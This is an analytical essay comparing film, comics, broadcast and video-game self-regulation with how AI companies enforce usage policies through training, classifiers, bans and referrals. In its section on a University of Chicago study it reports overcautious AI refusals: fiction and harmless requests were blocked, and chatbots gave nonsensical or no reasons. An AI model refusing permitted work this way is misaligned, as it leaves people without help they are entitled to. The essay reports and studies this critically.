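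The $25,000 fine explains little of this obedience. In July 1934, the trade association agreed to fine any member that released a film without a seal, because the Catholic bishops' committee had asked for a penalty. Maltby calls the fine window dressing. The association never tried to collect it, and trying to would probably have broken antitrust law.

Abolishing the producers' jury had more effect. A studio that disagreed with Breen now had to appeal to the association's board in New York. Koppes describes the board as more hostile than the jury, since its members were business executives who thought Hollywood needed reining in, and Hays was there to speak for the industry as a whole. Studios seldom appealed and rarely won. Once Breen had refused a seal, they usually had to change the film or do without the seal.

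Releasing a film without a Production Code seal was expensive because the biggest studios also owned the highest-earning theatres. Paramount, Warner Brothers, Twentieth Century-Fox, RKO and Loew's (which owned MGM) controlled about 20 percent of American theatres. Those theatres took in 50 to 80 percent of exhibition revenue because they included the large downtown houses that showed new films first and charged the highest prices. On these figures, the average theatre in the chains earned between four and sixteen times as much as the average theatre outside them. Showings in the chains alone could recover half of a film's production costs.

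Each studio needed its competitors' theatres to sell a film nationally, because Warner Brothers was strong in Pennsylvania, Loew's in New York and New England, and Paramount in the Midwest and the South. The studios had all agreed not to distribute or release a film without a seal. A studio that broke the agreement risked losing access to most of the country's best theatres, and its rivals would lose little by shutting it out. This made it harder for a studio to profit from a daring film at the others' expense.

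Independent producers had to cooperate too, because most of them relied on the big companies for distribution. Howard Hughes discovered this with *The Outlaw*, a western that had received its seal in May 1941. Hughes advertised the film in ways the association had forbidden, and in 1946 it moved to revoke the seal. In *Hughes Tool Co. v. Motion Picture Ass'n of America, Inc* (Bright, 1946), Hughes's company asked a federal court to prevent the revocation and to stop the association's members from combining to block the film. Judge Bright refused. The Motion Picture Herald (1946) reported that Hughes's contract with the distributor United Artists depended on the seal, and that the film would become "a renegade product" without it. The *Herald* was not neutral, since its publisher, Martin Quigley, had helped to create the Code. The association withdrew the seal that September. Many theatres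 then refused *The Outlaw*, but it drew large audiences at others, partly because of the scandal.

Studios also cooperated because the PCA's advice saved them money, whether or not they feared a penalty. Breen advised Columbia to shoot an alternative to a gallows scene in *His Girl Friday*, since states and countries without capital punishment almost always cut such scenes. According to Maltby, the separate beds for married couples in Hollywood films met a British requirement.

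The system was vulnerable because it relied on a few companies acting together. According to the Flinders University Library history of the trade association, the Justice Department challenged this arrangement in a 1938 antitrust suit, alleging that the major companies used the Code to censor the entire industry. The following year, the association clearly separated the PCA's rulings under the Code from its other advice. The association kept the seal, which remained powerful until the studios lost their theatres.

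### Comics and the wholesalers

Comics publishers depended on local wholesalers, who delivered bundles of comics and magazines to newsstands, drugstores and groceries and took back the unsold copies. Many towns had only one wholesaler, which could keep a comic out of the area by refusing to carry it.

In 1954 the publishers' new association hired Charles Murphy, a New York magistrate, to run its review office. Publishers submitted their pages before printing, and the reviewers marked what had to change. By the end of the year Murphy announced that his staff had rejected 126 stories and more than 5,600 drawings. Approved comics carried the seal on their covers, where wholesalers and shopkeepers could see it.

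William Gaines, the publisher who had testified before the Senate, cancelled his horror comics and in 1955 brought out milder titles without joining the association. Because these titles lacked the seal, wholesalers sent many of the bundles back unopened. Gaines then joined, quarrelled with the reviewers and gave up comic books within about a year. He kept *Mad*, which was outside the Code because it had changed from a comic book to a magazine in 1955.

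Dell, the largest comics publisher, never joined the association. It reviewed its own titles and printed a pledge to parents, and wholesalers kept carrying its comics. The seal was therefore not strictly compulsory. Wholesalers wanted protection from angry parents and local officials, and Dell's Disney comics gave them that without the seal.

The short-lived code of 1948 had also offered publishers a seal, but wholesalers were then willing to carry comics without it. That changed in 1954, mainly because the public campaign had frightened the wholesalers. A publisher that left the new association gave up much of its distribution.

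### Television without a gatekeeper

Television stations could broadcast straight into people's homes without a wholesaler or a theatre. Stations that subscribed to the NAB's television code could display its Seal of Good Practice on screen, and 63 percent of stations subscribed in 1967. The NAB checked subscribers' broadcast logs about twice a year. It rarely suspended a station, and the only penalty it could impose was the loss of the seal.

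Losing the seal was a weak penalty. A station without it kept its federal licence and could still carry network programmes and sell advertising. In 1959 dozens of stations lost the seal or gave it up because they would not stop advertising Preparation H, a haemorrhoid treatment, and they stayed on the air. Few viewers probably chose a channel by its seal, particularly where only two or three channels were available.

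The code had some effect because the national networks subscribed to it. Their editors applied it to the programmes the networks supplied to affiliated stations, including stations that had not subscribed. The networks had no control over programmes that a station produced locally or bought elsewhere.

Some of the NAB's rules were much easier to check than others. Its radio code allowed two and a half minutes of advertising in a 15-minute evening programme and nine minutes in an hour-long daytime one, according to the American Historical Association's *How Far Should the Government Control Radio?* (1946). Anyone with a log and a clock could catch a violation. The same code asked for "accepted standards of good taste", which a station could argue about indefinitely. Measurable standards are one of Campbell's five factors in successful self-regulation, along with the industry's incentives,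 its structure, the government's ability to regulate and public participation. But measurable rules were of limited help in television, where a station that broke them could lose only its seal.

### Video games and the shops

The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) enforces its ratings through contracts. For a boxed game, the publisher fills in a questionnaire and submits video that includes the most extreme content, and raters then assign an age category and content labels. The publisher promises to disclose everything relevant. If it hides something, the board can demand new labels and impose fines of up to $1 million.

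Publishers do not have to submit games to the ESRB, but Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo require a rating for games sold on their consoles and do not allow games rated Adults Only. Most large retailers have also refused to stock unrated or Adults Only games. Developers do not need a console maker's permission to release games on personal computers, and many of those games have no ESRB rating.

A stricter rating could be expensive for a publisher. In 2005 players of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* discovered a sex scene that the developers had left hidden in the game's files and that a downloadable modification could unlock. The ESRB changed the game's rating from Mature (17 and over) to Adults Only (18 and over), and retailers took the game off their shelves. Returned copies cost the publisher, Take-Two, about $25 million, which is 25 times the largest fine the board can now impose.

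Age ratings also depend on cashiers to enforce them. The Federal Trade Commission tested whether cashiers did so by sending 13- to 16-year-olds into shops and cinemas without a parent. The table gives the percentage who managed to buy each product.

| Year of test | Games rated Mature | Tickets to R-rated films | Music with a parental advisory label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85 | 46 | 85 |
| 2001 | 78 | 48 | 90 |
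| 2003 | 69 | 36 | 83 |
| 2006 | 42 | 39 | 76 |
| 2008 | 20 | 35 | 56 |
| 2010 | 13 | 33 | 64 |
| 2012 | 13 | 24 | 47 |

Game shops at first turned children away about as rarely as music shops did, but they eventually did so more often than cinemas did, although no federal law required it. Most of the improvement came after 2003, nearly a decade after the industry adopted ratings. Publishing the results probably gave retailers a reason to train their staff, but the Commission also published results for music shops, which improved much less. Game retailers also faced proposed state laws, and a few large chains sold a great many of the games, so decisions at a few head offices could change practice in thousands of shops.

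The tests measured only whether a teenager could buy a game alone, and a parent may still have bought it for them. They also covered shops when discs were still the usual way to buy a console game. No cashier checks the buyer's age for a download, so the check depends on how a family has set up its account.

### A rule, and two tests from radio

In these four industries, compliance depended on whether a gatekeeper would refuse unapproved work and how much the refusal cost, much more than on the official penalties. Studios feared losing theatres more than a fine that nobody collected, and an Adults Only rating hurt Take-Two because shops would not sell the game. The television code had no comparable gatekeeper, and over a third of stations did not subscribe. Four industries are too few to establish a general law, but radio adds two cases involving the same trade association ten years apart.

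The National Association of Broadcasters' 1929 radio code barred commercial announcements between 7 and 11 in the evening, the best hours for selling advertising. The association did not monitor compliance or punish violations. Stations widely disregarded the code, predictably, since a station that obeyed gave up revenue that a competitor could take by ignoring the rule.

The NAB still had no serious penalty for breaking its 1939 code, yet one provision helped take one of the country's best-known speakers off the air. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, had an audience of millions, and by 1938 his broadcasts had become openly antisemitic. He had lost his place on the CBS network in 1931 and had since bought time from dozens of individual stations. The new code said that stations should not sell time for discussing controversial issues, except during election campaigns. Instead,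 it said, they should provide the time free and balance the different sides. Many stations declined to renew Coughlin's contracts, and by the autumn of 1940 he had stopped broadcasting.

Coughlin could not reach listeners without the stations' transmitters, so the stations could keep him off the air by refusing to carry him. Many had reason to want him gone. His broadcasts brought protests, and stations that depended on federal licences had to consider their reputation in Washington. The code let a manager refuse him under a general rule without appearing to single out one priest, and it made competitors less likely to pick up the contract. Coughlin also faced other pressures, including the war in Europe and his superiors in the Church, so the code only partly explains his removal from the air.

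The same provision worked badly against less controversial buyers of airtime. The NAB had defended it by arguing that wealthy people could otherwise buy far more airtime than their opponents. But the American Historical Association noted in 1946 that regular political commentators usually spoke on sponsored programmes and might take sides on public issues, which violated the principle. Some networks told commentators to keep their controversial opinions to themselves, and others tried to hire commentators with a balance of views. Critics also accused companies of using sponsored entertainment to argue their side in industrial disputes, while trade unions, which could not buy time for their views, had to rely on whatever free time was available.

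A gatekeeper also needs a reason to refuse, which would explain why wholesalers kept delivering Dell's comics without a seal. A station that dropped Coughlin lost one troublesome customer, but a station that dropped a popular commentator could lose the sponsor and some of its audience.

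## How AI companies enforce their usage policies

Most customers reach an AI company's model through the company's own computers, so the company can refuse a request, withhold an answer or close an account without relying on a theatre chain or a wholesaler. It can also act earlier, while building the model.

### A violent scene for a novel

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a scene in which a man walks into his former office and shoots several people. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic bans violent fiction as such. OpenAI prohibits using its services for violence, but writing about a murder isn't violence. Anthropic prohibits content that would "promote, trivialize, or glorify graphic violence", and people could disagree about whether a thriller does that. The companies' systems still have to allow or refuse the request, usually within seconds.

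Developers make part of the decision months in advance, when they choose a model's training text. They often remove material related to requests that their policies forbid. Klyman quotes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which describes reducing the amount of "inappropriate erotic content" in the training data. Filtering makes a model worse at producing the filtered kind of content for every user. It works poorly for violence, because removing every text that describes a killing would remove much of the world's fiction, history and journalism. Filtering would probably make little difference to the novelist.

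Developers then train the model to refuse some requests. In a common method, people compare sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give the preferred kind more often. Meta wanted this training to reduce several risks in Llama 2, including terrorism, self-harm and unqualified medical advice, and Klyman notes that these matched the policy in the model's licence. The training can also make a model refuse harmless prompts, and Anthropic tested Claude 3 for this. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it trains ChatGPT to distinguish fictional or historical talk of violence from talk that is moving towards a threat. A model trained this way would probably write the office scene, perhaps with less gore than the novelist wanted. It might refuse to explain how the killer had altered his rifle, since an accurate answer would help a real attacker just as much.

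Separate programs called classifiers check what goes into the model and what comes out. A classifier estimates how likely text or an image is to belong to a category such as violence or self-harm, and the company chooses the score at which it will act. A lower threshold catches more violations but also blocks more innocent requests. OpenAI applies automated checks to prompts, answers and uploaded files, and usually responds to a detection with a warning or a block, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also mentions blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Hash-matching can find only files that someone has already catalogued, so it can't assess a newly written murder scene. A classifier can assess new text, but it may detect a shooting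 without recognizing that the scene is part of a novel.

If the novelist's requests keep triggering the classifiers, an employee may review the account. OpenAI also looks for patterns within long conversations and across several conversations, because a message that seems harmless alone can look different beside others. This could help the novelist, since weeks of messages about plot and dialogue are good evidence that the book is real, but it could hurt if one of those messages expressed anger at a real former boss.

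The company then decides whether to punish the user. OpenAI can send a warning, suspend the account temporarily or close it permanently. It says that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to closure. Anthropic can also throttle an account by slowing or limiting its use. OpenAI's users can appeal through a link in the notice they receive, though the company doesn't promise that a review will restore the account. OpenAI also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for instance by sending plainly unfounded notices.

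OpenAI has stopped considering the user's purpose for one kind of violent material. On 30 October 2026 it announced limits on what ChatGPT will say about past mass attacks, including reconstructions of an attack and details of the weapons used. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, even when the details are available elsewhere online. ChatGPT can therefore still take a novelist's purpose into account when the shooting is invented, but not when it is closely modeled on a real attack. The rule is defensible because a would-be attacker can also claim to be writing a novel and OpenAI has no way to check, but it also restricts historians and journalists.

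### Resellers, cloud companies and specialists

Many people use a model through another company's product. The model's developer may then see a single business account that mixes requests from thousands of people, and closing it over one person's violation would cut off all of them.

Developers enforce their usage policies partly by contract. Anthropic applies its policy to customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and to the users of any product built on Claude. The software company Databricks keeps a copy of OpenAI's usage policies in its own documentation, presumably to tell its customers that the rules apply to them too. Klyman found that developers' private contracts with cloud companies often restrict use, but could not determine how much those contracts changed the published policies.

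Until October 2022, businesses that built on OpenAI's models had to submit an application and wait for approval. OpenAI dropped the wait that month and compulsory registration in November, a few weeks before it released ChatGPT. It said it would instead use automated and manual monitoring to find violations. Reviewing every product in advance would have been hard to sustain as the number of products grew, whereas the PCA only had to review the output of one film industry.

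On 20 November 2026, OpenAI reintroduced advance approval, but only for anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform" or another service that lets third parties use its models directly. A business doesn't need approval merely because its application uses a model to power its own features. For example, a website that sells access to a range of chatbots would need approval, but a recipe app with a built-in assistant would not. The policy sets no criteria for approval and no deadline for a decision.

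Anthropic prohibits unauthorised resale, including services that route other people's requests through a consumer subscription. Its safeguards can also obstruct people with a good reason to ask. A security tester looking for a flaw in a client's network may type much the same thing as a criminal. Anthropic's rules permit the tester's work if the system's owner has authorised it, but a classifier cannot detect that authorisation. Customers can therefore apply for adjusted safeguards through the company's Cyber Verification Program or its Life Sciences Verification Program, though the policy names no such programme for novelists. Anthropic checks who the applicants are and what they do before adjusting the safeguards.

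A wave of account closures in November 2026 showed how little outsiders can learn about enforcement. In *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 collected complaints from ChatGPT users who had suddenly lost their accounts, some of whom paid $200 a month. One had joined an OpenAI access programme for cybersecurity work. Another said OpenAI had linked the account to one it had closed earlier, which the user denied owning, and had rejected an appeal after about an hour. OpenAI's support staff replied publicly to one complaint. They said they couldn't handle appeals on a public forum and directed the user to the official appeal channels, but did not explain why the account had been closed.

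A second Chinese report, 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), found that many of the people affected had resold or shared access. Some users guessed that OpenAI was clearing out resellers before the new approval rule took effect, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. People who break rules also complain about losing their accounts, so these posts don't show how many closures were mistakes. OpenAI had made at least one such mistake earlier, when it banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse". It restored the account with an apology 11 days later.

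### What the companies disclose

OpenAI has published most about its enforcement against child sexual abuse material. On 16 November 2026 it announced new warnings for people who try to find such material through ChatGPT. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the warning explains the consequences and directs the person to specialist help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

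The same day, OpenAI released a classifier that other organisations can use to find abusive images. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would therefore be about 1.9 times as likely to be correct, which OpenAI describes as roughly double. But that could mean a rise from 5 percent to 10 percent, with most flags still wrong, or from 45 percent to 90 percent, with few wrong flags left for reviewers to reject.

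Results from companies that tried the classifier early give limited evidence of its accuracy. At fal, which hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed that 72 percent of the classifier's high-confidence flags were previously uncatalogued abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures measure different things on different collections of images, so they can't be averaged into a general accuracy rate. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card for the classifier, with sections on its precision and its performance across demographic groups. Developers seldom release that much about enforcement, and Klyman concluded in 2024 that they rarely explained how they enforced their policies at all.

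OpenAI has released much less about violence. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company says that it contacts the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people, and that trained staff review the automated flags in context. It did not say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

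In one case, OpenAI passed information to the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Brazilian authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies might show whether the man was making a plan or playing out a story.

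OpenAI has been under pressure to report more people. Canadian authorities summoned the company after it emerged that the suspect in a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had used ChatGPT. OpenAI also planned to tell parents when it closed a teenager's account over violence, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*.

Companies also publish reports on particular investigations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts that the company banned. The accounts promoted a supposed research institute in Israel, whose website contained copied academic work and an index flattering to Russia. Reports like this explain how a campaign worked, but the company chooses which cases to publish and can't describe campaigns it failed to notice.

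Error rates, which measure how often a system flags innocent people or overlooks guilty ones, are mostly missing. So are base rates, which measure how common the dangerous behaviour is. Without a base rate, even a low error rate can mislead. In an invented example, 10 million people discuss violence with a chatbot in a month and 100 of them are planning an attack. A system that caught 95 of the planners and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others would still flag about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than 1 percent of its flags would be correct, and staff would have to pick those out. Any search for something very rare among a large number of people has the same problem. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its 200 referrals were mostly well founded, or how many more it should have made.

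OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The company says it will include relevant data on how well its safeguards work, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing the number of bans, chats that ChatGPT ended, or errors in guessing users' ages.

### The University of Chicago study

Because the companies provide so little data, researchers have had to study enforcement from outside. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the rules of 14 American text and image generators with what users said about them in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*. They collected 51 web pages in late 2024, and at least two researchers read and coded each one.

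The rules for all 14 tools prohibited users from trying to bypass restrictions. Companies disclosed using automated detection for seven tools and human review for five. For 12 tools, they made users responsible for both inputs and outputs. Only five tools had a clearly described appeal process outside the courts, and most of these processes covered restricted accounts, not blocked requests. The image generator DreamStudio told users unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt.

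For the other half of the study, the researchers searched seven Reddit forums for words such as "ban", "censor" and "filter". They found 5,185 posts, kept the 1,123 that were relevant, and analysed a random sample of 130 along with their 3,839 comments. The discussions were about creative work with six tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. Users of all six said the tool had blocked plainly malicious requests, and some were glad of it, but users also had many complaints.

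| Complaint | Tools affected, out of six |
|---|---|
| Rules applied without regard to context, such as fiction | 6 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 5 |
| Similar requests treated differently | 5 |
| Unclear or nonsensical explanations | 5 |
| Vague or missing rules | 3 |
| Slow or useless appeals | 3 |

Writers of horror, fantasy and historical fiction often ran into the rules on violence. One person pointed out that a medieval story will probably contain fighting. Another could not ask for a "headshot", meaning a portrait, apparently because the word also describes a shooting. A third found that a picture of Batman marrying Catwoman was forbidden but one of Nightwing marrying Starfire was allowed. ChatGPT told one user that it didn't know why it had withheld a pencil sketch of a fox. It may well have had no information about the filter's decision. Users found that when chatbots did give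 reasons, they were often nonsense.

One person waited five months for OpenAI to restore an account. Another had received so many warnings that they began to drop ideas without trying them, because they worried about the filter. Scriptwriters who knew the Production Code must have done the same.

The study is good evidence that these failures happened, but it doesn't reliably measure how often. Its search terms were bound to turn up complaints, and people seldom post about a request that went smoothly. The table counts tools for which the researchers found at least one complaint, so a tool with two angry users counts as much as one with two thousand. The praise for blocking malicious requests is also hard to interpret, since people who obtained something forbidden had good reason to keep quiet. Companies have also since replaced the models and filters they used in 2024.

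The researchers recommended clearer explanations, better appeals and, where possible, warnings instead of blocks, according to a summary by the University of Chicago. They also wanted companies to publish their lists of banned terms. Publishing them would help honest users, but also the people the lists are meant to stop. Explaining an individual decision to the person affected carries less risk and would address most of the complaints.

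### How this differs from reviewing a script

The PCA's examiners had a few days to comment on a script for a film that a studio meant to show to the public. AI companies' automated checks run in seconds and cover private drafts, idle questions and conversations that nobody will ever publish. No human staff could read all of that, so the companies rely on software for nearly every decision, and human reviewers see only the cases it flags.

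Enforcement happens too quickly to allow much of the bargaining that shaped *The Lady Eve*. A chatbot may offer the novelist a milder version of the shooting, much as Breen suggested a tamer love scene, but the novelist can't negotiate with a classifier. Preston Sturges could safely rewrite his script because Breen expected studios to send back revisions. A user who keeps rewording a refused request may appear to be trying to get around the safeguards, which both OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit. Negotiation is now available mainly to large customers, such as the partners to whom OpenAI grants exceptions.

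A studio that lost an argument with Breen could appeal to a board that answered to the whole industry. An AI user appeals to the company that made the decision, and no shared tribunal hears cases from several companies or builds up common precedents. But without a common system, a novelist can take a refused request to a competitor, while a studio whose film the PCA refused had no comparable alternative. The novelist can also write the scene by hand, so a refusal usually makes the work slower and less convenient but doesn't keep it from an audience.

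### Open-weight models and outside gatekeepers

A developer loses most of these controls when it releases a model's weights. The novelist can download the files and run the model on a home computer, where the developer cannot see prompts, run classifiers or suspend an account. The effects of data filtering and refusal training remain in the model, but users can weaken them with further training. The licence still formally binds the user, but to enforce it the developer would have to learn of a violation, identify the person responsible and probably go to court.

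Sites that distribute models can fill a small part of the gap. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) traces how the largest, Hugging Face, wrote its rules. In 2022 the site had fairly clear standards for comments and discussions, but it had no stated principles for disputes over models, which it left to public discussion. A revision in June 2023 gave it wide discretion to remove material, including anything that infringes a licence or breaks any applicable law. Hugging Face can therefore refuse to carry a model, somewhat as a comics wholesaler could refuse to carry a comic, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

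Social media companies partly control where people can show what they make. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined 40 platforms and found that 25 explicitly applied their existing rules to AI-generated material. The rules of the other 15 didn't mention AI but still covered it. Some platforms also restrict making money from such content. These rules apply equally to output from open-weight models and from ChatGPT, but only if the user posts it.

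App stores and payment companies look more like the gatekeepers of older media, because they can deny a business its customers or income. Apple excludes pornographic apps from its store, and Google requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive results. Their power over the big AI companies is limited, since anyone can open a chatbot in a web browser and business customers usually connect through a cloud service. Removal from an app store would therefore hurt an AI developer less than losing access to the big theatres would have hurt a film studio.

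Payment companies have more influence over small sites that depend on card sales. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models and the pictures people make with them, tightened its rules on sexual content under pressure from payment companies. Its card processor withdrew in May anyway, because the site still allowed explicit AI-generated images. Civitai stayed online and looked for other ways to accept payments. Payment companies can't put this kind of pressure on someone who runs a free model at home.

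## Who gains control of the rules

The power to refuse a seal or close an account is useful to people who care little about protecting an audience. Capture means steering rules towards one group's interests and away from their stated purpose. Critics have alleged it of film, comics and television codes, usually by pointing out that somebody profited. Profit is weak evidence of capture, because a rule that serves its stated purpose will normally benefit someone too.

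A better test takes the rule's stated purpose and compares it with the answers to three questions:

- Who gains from the rule, and would they gain as much from one written only to serve the stated purpose?
- Who drafted it?
- Who may overrule it or grant exceptions?

Suppose an association of toymakers bans loose magnets because children swallow them. Members who make wooden toys gain, but the ban still serves its stated purpose. If the association then bans magnets sealed inside toys where children can't reach them, those members gain again without making children any safer. Such a gap between a rule and its stated purpose is the best evidence of capture. Knowing who drafted the rule helps explain the gap, and knowing who can overrule it helps predict whether the gap will last. Comparing a rule with its purpose can't reveal motives, which are often mixed, and it works badly when the purpose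 is so vague that almost any rule would serve it.

### Pressure groups

The Production Code had a similarly vague purpose, which was to keep films from lowering their viewers' moral standards. Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest from St Louis, wrote the 1930 text, drawing partly on the industry's earlier lists of things to avoid. Breen and Martin Quigley, both Catholic laymen, negotiated the terms of enforcement with the bishops in the spring of 1934, at the Archbishop of Cincinnati's residence. Breen, whom Koppes calls the Church's man in Hollywood, then ran the PCA on a salary of $60,000 a year.

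Catholics drafted the Code, but the bishops had no formal say in Breen's decisions, and appeals went to the film association's own board. The Church's power came from the threat of another boycott, so a studio might still have to negotiate with the bishops after the PCA had approved its film. In 1941 the PCA approved *Two-Faced Woman*, an MGM comedy in which Greta Garbo's character poses as her own twin to win back her husband. The Legion of Decency condemned it. MGM withdrew the film and added a scene in which the husband discovers the ruse early, so that he no longer seems to be attempting adultery. The Legion then lifted its condemnation.

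Koppes argues that the studios also used the Church to discipline each other, so the PCA was not simply a victory for the Church. The big studios behaved as a cartel, a group of companies that agree to limit competition among themselves. Making a daring picture was like secretly cutting prices, and the PCA put a stop to it. On this account, Breen represented Hollywood to the bishops as well as the bishops to Hollywood, and part of his job was to suggest to the bishops that they would not get a better deal from anyone else.

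The studios did prosper under the PCA. Koppes thinks attendance may have returned to its 1930 peak by 1936. The big companies also never tried to overturn *Mutual*, the 1915 ruling that allowed states to censor films. Joseph Burstyn, an independent who wanted to show an Italian film, brought the challenge that succeeded in 1952. Neither the studios' prosperity nor their failure to challenge *Mutual* proves much, because the whole economy was recovering by 1936 and Koppes concedes that the Supreme Court was unlikely to change its mind before the Second World War.

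Koppes is persuasive about why the studios accepted strict enforcement, but the cartel argument can't explain what the Code prohibited, because even a much looser standard would have stopped the studios from undercutting each other if it was uniform. The Church heavily influenced the content of the rules, and the studios benefited because the rules bound all of them.

No child-safety group has anyone like Breen inside an AI company. OpenAI appointed a council of outside experts on well-being in October 2025, but the council can only advise. Campaigners have mostly had to work through lawmakers, voters and the press. Of these groups, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews films, games and apps for parents, has had the closest dealings with OpenAI, at times as its partner and at others as its opponent.

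In 2025 Common Sense co-sponsored a California bill to protect children who use chatbots. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense and OpenAI then prepared rival ballot measures. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense's would have barred children from some AI systems. Under both, only the measure with more "yes" votes would win. OpenAI could therefore have blocked the stricter rules without persuading anyone to vote against them, as long as its own measure got more "yes" votes.

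On 9 January 2026 the two merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the text. Companies would have had to estimate users' ages, give parents controls, prevent chatbots from fostering emotional dependence in children or simulating romance with them, and submit to independent safety audits. The state's attorney general would have enforced the act.

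A pressure group had won control of the drafting, but other campaigners thought OpenAI had won overall. Two groups that had sponsored earlier AI laws circulated a letter about the measure among legislators, and LAist reported critics' complaint that the measure would shield technology companies from accountability. In March EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw it. EPIC said the measure would limit families' ability to sue, at a time when at least seven families were suing OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations.

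If EPIC read the measure correctly, the limit on lawsuits is the kind of gap the test is meant to find, because it protects the company, while the audits and age checks protect children. A defender could call the limit a concession needed to win OpenAI's support, and Common Sense may have judged it worthwhile after losing the previous year's bill. The measure would also have amended the California constitution, so if its rules had turned out to be too weak, the legislature could not have changed them without going back to the voters.

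By September the negotiation had moved to the legislature. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Newsom signed several bills on children's use of the internet, including limits on chatbot sessions. One is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's part in negotiating it and suggests that it could become a national standard. Although OpenAI also helped shape this text, it is an ordinary law that the legislature can amend when it likes. In terms of who can overrule the rules, this is better for the campaigners than the ballot measure would have been.

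### Established firms

William Gaines had good reason to suspect that his competitors wrote the Comics Code against him. They drafted it through their new association, whose president, John Goldwater, was one of the publishers of *Archie*. The code barred the words "horror" and "terror" from titles and banned vampires, werewolves, ghouls and the walking dead. These rules affected Gaines's company, EC, which published *The Vault of Horror* and *Tales from the Crypt*, but not *Archie*, a comedy about teenagers.

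The ban on words in titles looks particularly convenient for EC's competitors, since taking "horror" off a cover does not remove any gruesome pictures inside. But senators and newspapers had also complained most about EC's comics, and a committee of parents with no money in the business would probably have banned severed heads too. Some publishers that joined the association, such as Harvey, also had to give up horror titles. The code favored publishers of harmless comics over publishers of frightening ones, which was roughly its stated purpose.

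The quarrel that ended Gaines's career in comic books is harder to defend. In 1953 EC had published "Judgment Day", a science fiction story by Al Feldstein and Joe Orlando. An astronaut from Earth inspects a planet of robots that wants to join a galactic republic. He finds that orange robots keep blue ones in poor housing and menial jobs, although they are identical under their coloured casings. He turns the planet down. In the last panel he takes off his helmet, and the reader sees that he is black.

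After the reviewers rejected another story, EC wanted to reprint this one in a comic dated early 1956. As Gaines and Feldstein later told it, Charles Murphy, who ran the review office, said the astronaut could not be black. Gaines threatened to take the matter to the press. Murphy then asked EC to remove the beads of sweat from the astronaut's skin. Gaines and Feldstein refused, the story appeared unchanged, and EC published no more comic books.

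This account comes only from two men with a grievance, speaking years afterwards. If it is accurate, Murphy's demand fails the test on stated purpose, because the code did not bar black heroes and prohibited ridicule of racial groups. Yet the demand is poor evidence of capture by rival publishers, since none of them stood to gain from the colour of an astronaut's skin. Murphy may have been prejudiced, worried about sales in the segregated South, or tired of Gaines. The episode is more relevant to the question of who may overrule a decision. Gaines got his way by threatening bad publicity, and a publisher with a less embarrassing case would have had little leverage.

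The NAB's limits on advertising are a better example of a code that enriched its authors. By the 1970s its television code limited network affiliates to nine and a half minutes of commercials and other non-programme material per hour of prime time. The association presented these limits as protection for viewers. In 1979 the Justice Department sued, arguing that stations had agreed to restrict the supply of advertising time and that this raised its price. If every station in a city sells fewer minutes, advertisers must bid against each other for what is left.

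The code also generally barred commercials shorter than a minute from advertising more than one product. A company that wanted to promote both shampoo and toothpaste in a 30-second spot had to buy two spots. In 1982 Judge Harold Greene held that this rule was illegal because it made some advertisers buy more time than they wanted, which artificially raised demand. He left the limits on commercial minutes for trial, but the NAB settled first and soon gave up its codes.

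Both rules were profitable, but the limit on commercial minutes did much more for viewers than the one-product rule. Most viewers would probably welcome fewer minutes of commercials, so that limit served its stated purpose as well as the stations' profits. The NAB could say that the one-product rule made the breaks feel less cluttered, but a viewer who had to watch two commercials instead of one might not have noticed.

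Restrictions on competitors in AI usage policies have the same mixture of motives. Training a model on another model's answers, which developers call distillation, can reproduce some of the other model's abilities at a fraction of the original cost. Developers don't want to sell answers to customers who will use them to become competitors. In 2024 Klyman found that 16 of 30 developers prohibited using their models to build a competing service, and six others prohibited training other models on their outputs. The remaining eight had no explicit ban of either kind.

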